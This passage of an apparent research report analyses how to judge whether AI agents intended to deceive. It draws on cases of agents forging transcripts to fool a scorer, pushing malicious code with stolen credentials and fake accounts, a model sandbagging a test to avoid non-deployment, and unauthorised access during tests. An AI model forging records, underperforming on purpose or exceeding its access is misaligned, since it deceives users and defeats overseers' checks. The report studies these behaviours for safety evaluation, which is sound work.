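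METR also mentions less purposeful explanations. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something interesting. Some were carrying out assignments from other agents, and a researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in some cases. An agent that has learned to accept assignments may join an attack without aiming at the attack's goal, much as the dog may whine without aiming to mislead its owner. Investigating that training was outside the scope of METR's work.

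### Whom did the agents mean to fool?

The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their own transcripts. They found ways to make a transcript show a false result or a different command from the one that ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such forgeries, all of them small experiments. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. No scorer was reading the transcripts, so under the 2023 definition of deception, the agents attempted to deceive a scorer but did not succeed.

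But people could also have read the same transcripts. If a modeler uses a single variable for whether "the reader" thinks the agent captured the flag legitimately, an agent that wanted to pass would count as intending to mislead everyone who read the transcript, including METR. With separate variables for the scorer and for human readers, the agent would count as intending to mislead only the scorer, unless it thought that a human could affect its score.

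In this case, the agreed requirements do settle the disagreement. The single variable has no value for the possibility that a forgery fools the scorer but not a human, so its values are not exhaustive and the model is inapt. The remaining question is whether the agent expected a human to check, which is a factual one.

Human investigators and AI analysts interpreted one incident differently. An agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The human investigators regard this as straightforwardly deceptive, but the AI analyst that wrote up the incident did not clearly say so. A second AI analyst suggested that even this write-up might overstate the problem, because other agents had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

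These interpretations differ in what they assume the agent believed. If the agent thought the owner had approved the change, it had less reason to disguise it. The investigators could look for signs of that belief in the transcript, or a tester could recreate the situation and tell the agent the owner had refused. So this is a dispute about evidence, but it shows how an unstated assumption about an agent's beliefs can change the verdict on a real act.

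METR calls its answers preliminary. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classification of motives in detail, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analysing. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

The investigators also could not experiment on the unreleased model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, they could have given some agents the scorer's source code and others a working solution, to see which still attacked Hugging Face. That would have been much better evidence about the agents' motives than a count of what they wrote. Perhaps nobody will ever establish what these agents wanted, but that would be because of missing evidence, not the criteria for apt models.

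### Finding the sentence where a model commits to deceiving

Researchers with access to a model can measure how its behaviour depends on each step of its reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did this with four reasoning models in five situations where a model can gain by deceiving. In one, the model plays a card game in which it can bluff. In another, it sells a used car with defects that only it has been told about. In a third, it guides someone through a maze and earns a fee for every instruction it gives.

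Researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after a sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and measured the proportion of continuations that ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised this proportion by more than 0.3, they called that point a commitment juncture. Among reasoning traces that ended in deception, the share with such a juncture ranged from 16.0% for one model to 58.2% for another. The juncture came, on average, between 57% and 67% of the way through the trace.

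Merrill and Srivastava also looked for the parts of the network responsible. Using only the card game, they picked out between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They then replaced the activity of these heads with activity from an honest continuation. This made the sentence that committed the model to deceiving less likely. Its average probability per token, or word fragment, fell by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other situations.

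This is good evidence about what causes deceptive output, but not about intention. Merrill and Srivastava state that their labels record deceptive actions, not intent. In the maze, they label every move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the guide simply made a mistake about the route.

A tester could combine their method with Ward and colleagues' by promising the guide a fixed fee however many instructions it gives, then sampling another 50 continuations. If the detours became much rarer, the guide had probably been making them for the money, but if they continued at the same rate, poor navigation would be a better explanation. With 50 continuations in each condition, a drop from 60% to 30% would be about three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

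### Does the network contain a single causal model?

A tester who distrusts a system's behaviour and written output might hope to find its causal model in the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by looking for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out and that explains its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation.

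Researchers trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that did so perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations, or 45,543 in total.

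They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithm's parts under intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

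This is close to conceptual underdetermination. The researchers' criteria were too permissive to select one explanation, even though they knew every connection in the XOR network and could run any intervention. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria may help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. They also consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough to predict and control what the network does.

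The 45,543 explanations need not each imply a different verdict about intention, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and only locate it in different neurons. Where a coding agent stores the fact that its tests failed makes no difference to whether it lied. The relevant question is whether all the valid explanations agree that the agent represented the failure and that its report depended on what the reviewer would believe. This experiment cannot show how often explanations would disagree about those two points, because a network that computes XOR has no reviewer and no goal. Networks this small may also be a poor guide to language models, though Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

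### Which disputes could an experiment end?

In most of these real tests, the rival verdicts rest on different claims about what an agent believed or wanted, and a tester could in principle decide between them with a further experiment. The disputes constructed in the previous section are different. Suppose a tester could run any experiment on the agent that falsely reported "Done".

The tester guarantees that the user will believe the task is done, and the agent sends "Not finished". (This assumes that the agent lies only for a strict gain, since the guarantee makes the two reports in that example worth the same.) By the behavioural definition, the agent had intended the false belief. A defender of the two-option model can accept this result but reply that "Not finished" became a serious possibility only because of the guarantee. Both sides can predict every run correctly and still disagree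 about which alternatives to count. A tester who uses the behavioural definition has in effect already sided with the three-option model, because that definition lets the agent choose any message it can send.

An experiment on the coding agent would not end that dispute either. If the tester convinced the reviewer that the tests pass but left the checklist incomplete, the agent would still file its false report. If the tester instead completed the checklist, the agent would report honestly, again assuming that it lies only for a strict gain. Both models make these predictions, so the two sides would be left arguing about the word "belief". More observations would give a better estimate of how often an agent is honest, but they would not show whether to rank its reports by frequency or by duty.

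None of these studies measures how often apt models disagree about intention. METR sorted the agents' motives into categories, and Merrill and Srivastava labelled outcomes, but neither built causal models of the agents' choices that could be compared with rivals. Méloux and colleagues counted rival explanations, but the network they studied had no intentions.

Researchers could measure the rate of disagreement by taking a sample of misleading reports and having several people model each one independently. They would discard any model that failed the agreed requirements and calculate a verdict from each of the rest. Where the verdicts conflicted, they would run further tests to resolve disagreements about the agent's beliefs and goals. Any conflict that remained would count as residual disagreement. The result would depend on who built the models, since people with the same training might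 all leave out the same option and appear to agree.

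## Does disagreement mean there is no fact about the AI's intent?

Some disagreements would remain after every experiment. In the status-report case, an AI agent stops a task early and tells its user "Done". If the agent could only have chosen between two false reports, it did not intend the user's false belief. If it could also have reported "Not finished", it did intend that belief. Philosophers have faced the same difficulty about causes, and few of them have concluded that nothing causes anything. So the disagreement may not mean that there is no fact about what the agent intended.

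### Rules for combining verdicts

McDonald divides any account of causation based on causal models into three parts: a test to apply to each model, criteria for which models are apt, and a rule for combining the results. Many accounts use an any-model rule, under which one event causes another if at least one apt model passes the test. Ned Hall's account uses a unanimity rule, under which every apt model must pass. A third possibility is an indeterminacy rule, which gives a definite answer only when all apt models agree.

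The same rules can be applied to intention. If both models of the status report are apt, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Did the agent intend the false belief? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any-model | Yes | Showing that the three-option model is inapt |
| Unanimity | No | Showing that the two-option model is inapt |
| Indeterminacy | Indeterminate | Showing that either model is inapt |

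"Indeterminate" here means that learning more facts would not settle the question, much as counting the hairs of a man with thinning hair would not settle whether he is bald. This applies only to whether the agent intended the false belief. In both models the agent intended its report to be on time, so all three rules agree about that.

McDonald considers the choice of rule less important than it looks, because adjusting the criteria for aptness can compensate for it. The criteria have to exclude every model that wrongly implies causation under the any-model rule, and every model that wrongly implies its absence under the unanimity rule. That is reassuring for a philosopher who is free to adjust the criteria until the verdicts seem right, but when the criteria themselves are in dispute, the rule determines which side bears the burden of proof. Gallow (2018) points out in *Causation, Production,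 and Dependence* that the any-model rule makes it easy to establish that something is a cause and hard to establish that it isn't, because that requires checking all the correct models. The unanimity rule has the opposite effect.

Every rule needs some limit on background possibilities. Suppose the agent could also have sent "Done" while cutting off the user's electricity, so that the user never saw the report. That option is worth 0, but if the user were guaranteed to have power, it would be worth 1, as much as the report the agent actually sent. A model with this option therefore implies that the agent intended the user to have electricity, and the any-model rule requires only one such model to attribute that intention to the agent.

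The unanimity rule has the opposite problem. For almost any lie, we can construct a causal model in which the liar could only choose between equally convincing wordings of it. In that model, the listener is deceived whatever the liar does, and no agent intends what it believes would happen anyway. If such models were always apt, then under the unanimity rule almost no liar would ever intend to cause a false belief, and under the indeterminacy rule almost every case would be indeterminate.

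### Can both verdicts be true?

McDonald proposes that we stop combining the verdicts and accept each one relative to its own background possibilities. In one example behind this proposal, the Prince of Wales has agreed to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is open for only fifteen minutes a day, the palace puts out biscuits only during those same minutes, and walking between the greenhouse and the biscuits takes at least twenty minutes.

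If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, the Prince could either eat biscuits or water the plant, but not both. If he had not eaten biscuits, he would have watered the plant, so eating them caused the plant to wilt. By the same reasoning, if the biscuits gave him a stomachache, his failure to water the plant caused the stomachache. Both conclusions seem wrong if he could have done both things or neither. But under the any-model rule, both would be true without qualification.

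McDonald considers a stricter criterion that would exclude these models by requiring a model to represent all the serious possibilities and no others. Eating biscuits and watering the plant is a serious possibility, so a model that leaves it out would be inapt. But if what makes a possibility serious depends on people's norms or interests, the earlier difficulty returns, because causation then depends on them too.

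According to McDonald's relativism, "eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt" is incomplete until we specify the background possibilities. It is true given the lock and the layout, and false given that he could have done both. People often conflate the claim that causation is independent of our minds and language with the claim that causal questions have a single determinate answer. McDonald's relativism keeps the first claim and rejects the second. We choose which background possibilities to ask about, but once we have chosen, what causes what is not up to us.

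Applied to the status report, relativism would make both verdicts true. The agent intended the false belief relative to a model in which it could have sent "Not finished", but not relative to one in which it could only have sent one of the two false reports. This is less strange than it sounds, because the verdicts concern different comparisons. The agent sent "Done" rather than "Done, minor notes" to be on time, and it sent "Done" rather than "Not finished" to make the user believe the task was done.

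Intention differs from causation, however, because an agent may have its own view of what it could have done. Nothing about the Prince's plant determines whether to hold the lock fixed, but Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition of intention uses the causal model that represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the report form rejects "Not finished". In its own model, it can only choose between the two false reports, so it doesn't intend the false belief, even though it could in fact have been honest. An analyst who included the honest option would misdescribe the agent's reasons, despite describing the form correctly.

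So relativism about causation does not by itself imply relativism about intention. The agent's own view of its options, if the agent has one, could settle which background possibilities matter. But a person who lies out of habit may never consider telling the truth, and a language model may produce "Done" without comparing it with any alternative. If nothing in the agent settles what its options were, McDonald's relativism seems to apply to intention too.

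McDonald allows that some background possibilities are more useful to ask about than others. People seem to prefer causal claims that hold in many everyday situations, because they can rely on such claims without keeping track of unusual facts like the palace's locks. This would favour the three-option model for an agent that usually writes its reports in free text. But this is only a reason to be more interested in that model's verdict, and the other model's verdict would still be true.

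### Could every correct model give the same answer?

Gallow wants a theory of causation that makes combining verdicts unnecessary. Under Gallow's principle of Model Invariance, two correct models that both contain a possible cause and its effect must agree on whether the first caused the second. We could then build any correct model and trust its verdict.

This is useful only if we know which simplifications leave a model correct. Gallow lets us remove a variable whose causes lie outside the model and replace it with its actual value, as long as every remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. For example, a model of a match being struck can leave out oxygen if there is oxygen in the room. If there is none, removing oxygen would give a model in which the match stays unlit whether or not anyone strikes it, which wrongly implies that striking matches never matters. Gallow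 has a similar rule for variables whose causes are inside the model, which lets us remove a simple intermediate step.

These simplifications cause trouble for most theories. Suppose again that Suzy breaks a window with a rock, and that Billy would have thrown his if she had not. ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, WB is 1 if the window breaks, and a new variable, SH, is 1 if Suzy's rock hits it:

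- SH = ST
- BT = not-ST
- WB = SH or BT

The usual way to show that Suzy's throw was a cause is to hold BT at 0 and suppose that she did not throw. But BT is a simple intermediate step, so Gallow's rule allows us to remove it:

- SH = ST
- WB = SH or not-ST

The model no longer has a variable for Billy that we could hold fixed. If Suzy does not throw, the window still breaks, whether or not we hold SH fixed. A theory that relied on holding BT fixed would therefore change its verdict when we removed a variable that seemed irrelevant.

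Gallow's solution is to look at one equation at a time. In the equation for the window, we treat Suzy's throw and her rock's impact as if they could vary separately. Given that she throws, the window breaks if and only if her rock hits it, so the breakage depends on the impact, which in turn depends on her throw. We can trace this chain from the throw to the breakage in both models without mentioning Billy.

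Not every chain of this kind is enough for causation. Chris smokes and gets cancer, has chemotherapy because of the cancer, and survives because of the chemotherapy, but smoking did not cause Chris to survive. One restriction Gallow therefore adds is that the alternatives must match from one link to the next. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left. He used his left hand rather than his right because of the bite, but the taxi stopped because he hailed it rather than doing nothing. The alternatives differ, so this chain does not make the bite a cause of the taxi stopping. Gallow's theory also distinguishes default values from departures. According to the abstract of the published version, a cause is something that transmits a departure from the default to its effect.

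In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther argue that theories which hold other variables fixed imply, wrongly, that flipping a railway switch is a cause of the train's arrival. They say that Gallow's theory avoids this problem, although they defend a different analysis.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention does not satisfy Model Invariance. In the earlier example about the length of a report, the agent intended the false belief only if the model included length, a variable that Gallow's rules allow us to remove.

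One possible repair is to count an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it would make honesty more attractive, even if honesty would still be worth less than lying. In both models, guaranteeing the belief raises the value of the honest report from −2 to 8, so the agent intended the belief in both. But this test has problems of its own:

- It misses outcomes that matter only together. In the version of the code-reviewer case where approval requires both a complete checklist and a reviewer who thinks the tests pass, guaranteeing just one does nothing for honesty, so the agent would intend neither.
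- It includes welcome extras. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a false belief, loses 5 for a long report and gains 2 for being honest. Lying is worth 1 and honesty is worth 2 − 5 = −3. If a short report were guaranteed, honesty would be worth 2, so the agent lied to keep the report short and would have lied even if it gained nothing from the belief. Yet guaranteeing the belief raises honesty from −3 to −2, so the repaired test would count the belief as intended.

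A better repair might be to consider one equation at a time, as Gallow does for causation, but this would not resolve the status-report case. The models there differ in what the agent could have done, not in whether they include an inessential variable. Gallow's condition on equations excludes the simplest two-option model, but not the version with a variable for whether the user opens the report. Model Invariance then implies that at least one of the two models is incorrect, but gives no way to tell which.

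### Choosing a model and defending it

Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect there to be one correct model. In their view, the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but the choice of variables is partly subjective, and so are judgments about what caused what. They consider it reasonable, for example, for an engineer to blame a serious traffic accident on the design of the road, a sociologist on the pub nearby, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup.

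People still have to justify their choice of model. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to defend the model behind that claim, and the other side's lawyer needs to know which objections to it are legitimate. Halpern and Hitchcock think the best reason to reject a choice of variables is that it makes the equations inaccurate, misleading or incomplete, as when a model of the sergeant and the major leaves out conflicting orders.

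They also point out that anyone who says that one thing rather than another was the cause needs a variable whose value depends on which of them is right. In a murder trial, this might be the side from which the bullet entered. This requirement is a problem for the two-option model. To find out whether the agent sent "Done" to produce the belief or to be punctual, we need an option that would give it one without the other. "Done, minor notes" gives it the belief without punctuality, but only "Not finished" gives it punctuality without the belief. A lawyer could fairly object that the two-option model leaves out the option that would test the accusation. If the form had no button for "Not finished", however, the other side could reply that the model accurately represents a badly designed form.

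The philosopher of science James Woodward has tried to make such arguments more systematic. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), he assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for making them. According to McDonald, Woodward requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible and that a model represent only serious possibilities. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists Woodward among those who exclude some variables because intervening on them gives misleading information about their effects.

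These criteria do not decide between our two models. Someone can change the report, the user's belief or the time of arrival without changing the others. It is equally unclear in both models whether changing the user's belief means reassuring the user or finishing the task. The two sides disagree about the only remaining criterion, the requirement about serious possibilities.

Scientists often choose variables for more practical reasons. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends choices based on the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Someone investigating an AI agent might likewise leave out the user's belief because nobody recorded it. That could justify using a model without the belief, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the agent did not intend the user to hold it. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) argues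 that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt examines whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help choose between them.

In the traffic accident example, a partly subjective choice of model seems harmless because the answers are compatible, since the road, the pub and the breakup could all have contributed. The two models of the status report, however, give conflicting answers to the same yes-or-no question. Some authors require a modeler to justify a model, and McDonald interprets them as using the unanimity rule with criteria so strict that only one model, or one group of equivalent models, is apt. If both models of the status report withstand every legitimate objection, the criteria were not strict enough, and we have no verdict unless we have another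 reason to prefer one model, such as our purpose in asking.

### What makes it true that an agent has an intention?

The agent's own causal model could settle the disagreement about intent that the analysts cannot, but only if there is a fact about what that model contains. Philosophers disagree about what such a fact would consist in. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* contrasts two traditions.

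Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske think a belief is an internal representation that plays a particular role, such as keeping track of what is true. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett think instead that an agent has a belief if attributing it, together with certain desires and some degree of rationality, best explains or predicts what we observe about the agent.

If beliefs and goals are internal states, there can be a fact about the agent's intention even when two analysts' models tie. Suppose the agent's network generated "Not finished" as a possible report, predicted that the user would then know the truth, and rejected it for that reason. Then the three-option model would be right. If the network compared only the two false reports, the two-option model would be right, even if the agent could have written something else.

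A third possibility is that the network compared nothing. Thormann describes animal warning calls that both signal a predator and trigger flight. If the same stimulus always produces the same response, the animal has no separate belief and desire that could combine in other ways to produce different behaviour. If the agent produced "Done" like this, there would still be a fact about its intent, namely that it had none.

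Finding these states is hard. Researchers have looked for something like beliefs by giving a language model true and false statements, recording its internal activity, and training a second, simpler model to predict from that activity which statements are true. Accurate predictions show that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the language model believes anything. Thormann reports that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting such activity as belief: it should be accurate where the language model has knowledge, consistent, similar across different subjects, and actually used in producing the language model's answers. A representation of an option that the agent rejected would presumably have to meet a similar standard. Even then, several explanations of the network might fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found in networks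 that compute XOR. If those explanations disagreed about whether the agent had considered honesty, there would again be equally good causal models that disagree about its intent.

If what an AI intends depends on which explanation is best, and two explanations really are equally good, then no further fact makes one of them the true one. But whether they are equally good depends on what they have to explain. Thormann says that Davidson and Dennett limit the evidence to behaviour, while Lewis allows any physical fact about the agent. The philosopher David Chalmers adds a version for AI that includes a system's internal computations. Two explanations that explain behaviour equally well may therefore not explain the other evidence equally well.

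The two models of the status report may differ even in how well they explain the agent's behaviour. If the agent switches to "Not finished" once the user's belief is guaranteed, a defender of the two-option model has to say that the guarantee added an option. The three-option model explains both reports more simply, with the same goal and the same options. Someone who follows Davidson or Dennett would then have reason to conclude that the agent intended the false belief all along.

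Intent is harder to determine in an agent that never admits failure. If it always chooses "Done" over "Done, minor notes", its choices are equally consistent with wanting its users to hold a false belief and with caring only about punctuality. The second explanation is simpler, so an agent that lied consistently enough would seem not to want the false belief.

Thormann's own proposal suggests a way to avoid this. It defines simplified versions of belief and desire by what they do. Together, they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the agent desires if what it believes is true. They must also exist because they were useful for this, for instance in training, or because a designer intended them to do it. So it matters why the agent learned to say "Done". If training rewarded the report because users believed it, that counts in favour of the agent desiring that users believe it, even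 if the agent no longer considers telling the truth.

A history like this is not enough, because Thormann also requires that different beliefs be able to produce different behaviour. Otherwise the agent might have kept only a habit. Suppose the agent learns that a particular user distrusts one-word reports, and it writes that user a longer, more convincing false report even though it knows this will make it late. The agent still never tells the truth, but it would not have done this if it cared only about punctuality.

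## Can a safety evaluation work with an unresolved verdict?

People who test AI agents can't always wait for philosophers to agree on what makes a model apt. Suppose the agent that falsely reported "Done" is due for release next week. Its evaluators have run every experiment they can think of, and the two-option and three-option models still give opposite verdicts on whether it intended its user's false belief. How much this matters depends on what they need the verdict for. They might want to predict what the agent will do, decide whether to release or retrain it, find out whether the law requires them to report it, or assign blame.

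### Predicting what the agent will do

A purely conceptual disagreement doesn't affect prediction, because both sides expect the same behaviour. For example, if the developer added a clearly marked "Not finished" button, "Done" would still be worth 1 to the agent and "Not finished" 0, so both sides would expect it to keep sending "Done".

The word "intended" might even make predictions worse. Someone who hears that the agent intended to deceive its user may infer that it will lie about other things too. That depends on what the agent gains from causing false beliefs in other tasks, which testers can investigate directly.

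Disputes about facts are different. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

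Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Either training had improved the models, or they were more aware of being tested. Improvements from training should carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on being tested may not. An evaluator shouldn't just accept this disagreement, because further experiments could test these predictions and help decide between the two explanations.

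### Deciding whether to release or retrain

An evaluator can tolerate the disagreement when every apt model supports the same action. In the code-reviewer case, the two models differ on whether the agent intended the reviewer to believe something false, but in both, the agent used a false report to complete the checklist and get the approval. On either model, the developer should stop rewarding approvals won by false reports, and could use the test software to fill in the checklist.

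The same is true of the status report if the agent writes free text. Someone who accepts the three-option model will want to train the agent to choose honesty, while someone who thinks "Not finished" was never a serious possibility will want to make it one. In practice, both would train the agent to admit when a task is unfinished.

Some safety conclusions don't depend on an agent's aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about what the company's models can do and what they are inclined to do. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

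Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They could reach a conclusion about safety without first settling what the models were trying to do, because an agent's inability to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on whether it intended a user to believe something false.

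METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in May about another risk, that a model might automate research and development. It found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate but agreed with the company that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key areas.

Arguments from limited capability stop working once models become capable enough. They also assume that testers can measure what a model is able to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

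When a model may be hiding its abilities, testers only need to know whether it would do better under other conditions, not whether it intends to deceive them. Their measurement is just as wrong if the model underperforms out of habit. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was also fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the risk report.

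### When the two possible mistakes have different costs

Sometimes the best action depends on which verdict the evaluator accepts. In an example constructed for this report, an evaluator can retrain an agent or release it unchanged. The example assigns a loss of 20 to missing a deception, because the agent goes on to mislead people who rely on it, and a loss of 2 to a false alarm, because the developer retrains an agent that didn't need it.

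| Decision | Cost if the agent intended the false belief | Cost if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0 | 2 |
| Release unchanged | 20 | 0 |

Let p be the weight the evaluator gives to the verdict "intended". The expected cost of retraining is 2(1 − p), and the expected cost of release is 20p. Retraining is cheaper if

2(1 − p) < 20p, or p > 2/22 ≈ 0.09

An evaluator who gives both verdicts equal weight expects a loss of 1 from retraining and 10 from release. The evaluator could justify release only by giving "intended" a weight below one in eleven.

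The minimax regret rule leads to the same decision without any weights. A decision's regret is its loss minus the loss the best available decision would have produced. Retraining has a maximum regret of 2 and release has one of 20, so the rule selects retraining.

However, minimax regret depends on which options the evaluator considers, just as verdicts about intention do. Suppose the evaluator could also release the agent and exempt it from all later checks, with a loss of 50 if the agent intended the false belief and a gain of 19 if it did not. That gain is now the best outcome in the second column, so retraining has a regret of 2 + 19 = 21 there, and release without the exemption has a regret of 19.

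| Decision | Regret if intended | Regret if not intended | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Release unchanged | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Release and exempt from checks | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Under the rule, the best choice is now to release the agent unchanged. Adding the exemption to the list reversed the result, even though an evaluator following the rule would never choose the exemption. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the worst possible losses instead of the worst regrets. The worst losses are 2 for retraining, 20 for release and 50 for the exemption, so retraining is again the best choice.

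Caution can also be a poor policy across many agents. Suppose that 3 agents out of 100 intended to deceive and 97 did not. Retraining them all gives a total loss of 97 × 2 = 194, while releasing them all gives a loss of 3 × 20 = 60. An evaluator using minimax regret would still retrain each one, because the rule doesn't take into account how common deception is. This would matter if the criteria for aptness were so loose that almost every agent had at least one apt model in which it intended to deceive.

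False alarms may also do harm beyond the unnecessary retraining. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers thought chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language. Then one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had unconsciously prompted its signs. Funders withdrew from the whole field. If unfounded claims of deception made people ignore later warnings, the harm from a false alarm might rise from 2 to 10. The evaluator should then retrain the agent only if p is above 10/30, or about 0.33.

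### What does it mean to put a weight on a model?

A more basic objection to the calculation is that it makes no sense to give the three-option model a 9% chance of being correct if its dispute with the two-option model is conceptual, like the one about the number of trains. Minimax regret uses no weights, but it has the same problem because its table still treats the two verdicts as different ways the world might be.

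The best reply, I think, is to ask where the costs come from.

Releasing the agent is risky because it may mislead people who rely on it. Whether it will is a matter of fact, and the two sides predict the same behaviour.

Let h be the probability that the agent will cause this harm if the developer releases it unchanged. Replacing p with h gives the same threshold, so the evaluator should retrain the agent if h is above 0.09. But h is an ordinary probability, which testers can estimate. Suppose the agent has one important task to do, and in realistic trials it sends a false report 30% of the time. If half of such reports would cause the harm, h is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the evaluator should retrain the agent without waiting for a verdict on its intentions.

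This reply works only when the consequences depend on what the agent will do. A legal penalty may depend on the verdict itself, but a developer can still estimate the probability that a regulator or court would classify an incident as deception, because people could later find out the classification. With blame, there may be nothing further to find out. A weight could still express how much it matters to someone that the agent could have been honest, but anyone who uses such a weight should present it as a value judgment.

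### When the law refers to deception

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the text, lists four kinds of incident, one of which is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

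An ordinary false status report would not meet these conditions. One might meet them if the coding agent works inside the company that developed it, the code review is one of the company's controls, and the agent's change would switch off a safeguard against a catastrophic cyberattack. But the law does not define "deceptive techniques", and it is unclear whether "to subvert" refers to what the model was trying to do or only to the effect of its actions.

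If the phrase refers to the agent's purpose, the disagreement over whether it intended the reviewer to believe the report may not matter, because both causal models imply that it intended to get the change past the review. It is still unclear whether a false report is a deceptive technique when the agent did not intend anyone to believe it. In ordinary English it probably is, since "technique" describes a method, but a court could decide otherwise.

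A split like the one in the status-report case would be harder to handle. Suppose an agent tells the company's monitoring team "Done" without finishing a required safety check, and the other conditions in the law hold. If the law requires a purpose, the duty to report could depend on whether the developer uses the two-option or the three-option model. If the law requires only the effect, the developer must report under either model.

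A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are too short to settle a dispute about background possibilities, but the developer can report the incident without settling it. A report includes a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, so the developer could explain there that the classification is disputed. The developer may also amend the report after learning more.

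Reporting a doubtful case carries relatively little risk for a developer, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Failing to report can bring large developers civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to report when the verdict is split, although the law does not expressly require this.

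### Could a developer choose the convenient model?

A less cautious developer could present only the two-option model, show that it meets the agreed requirements, and conclude that there was no deception to report. This is the strongest argument against tolerating split verdicts, since the developer would not have to lie about any facts. Outsiders might never learn of the incident. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

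The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who sincerely accepts the two-option model might qualify for it. It would be harder to defend a developer who knew that another apt model led to the opposite verdict and did not mention it. The exception covers only statements, so the separate duty to report incidents still applies.

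A real dispute shows how much can depend on which explanation a developer emphasises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

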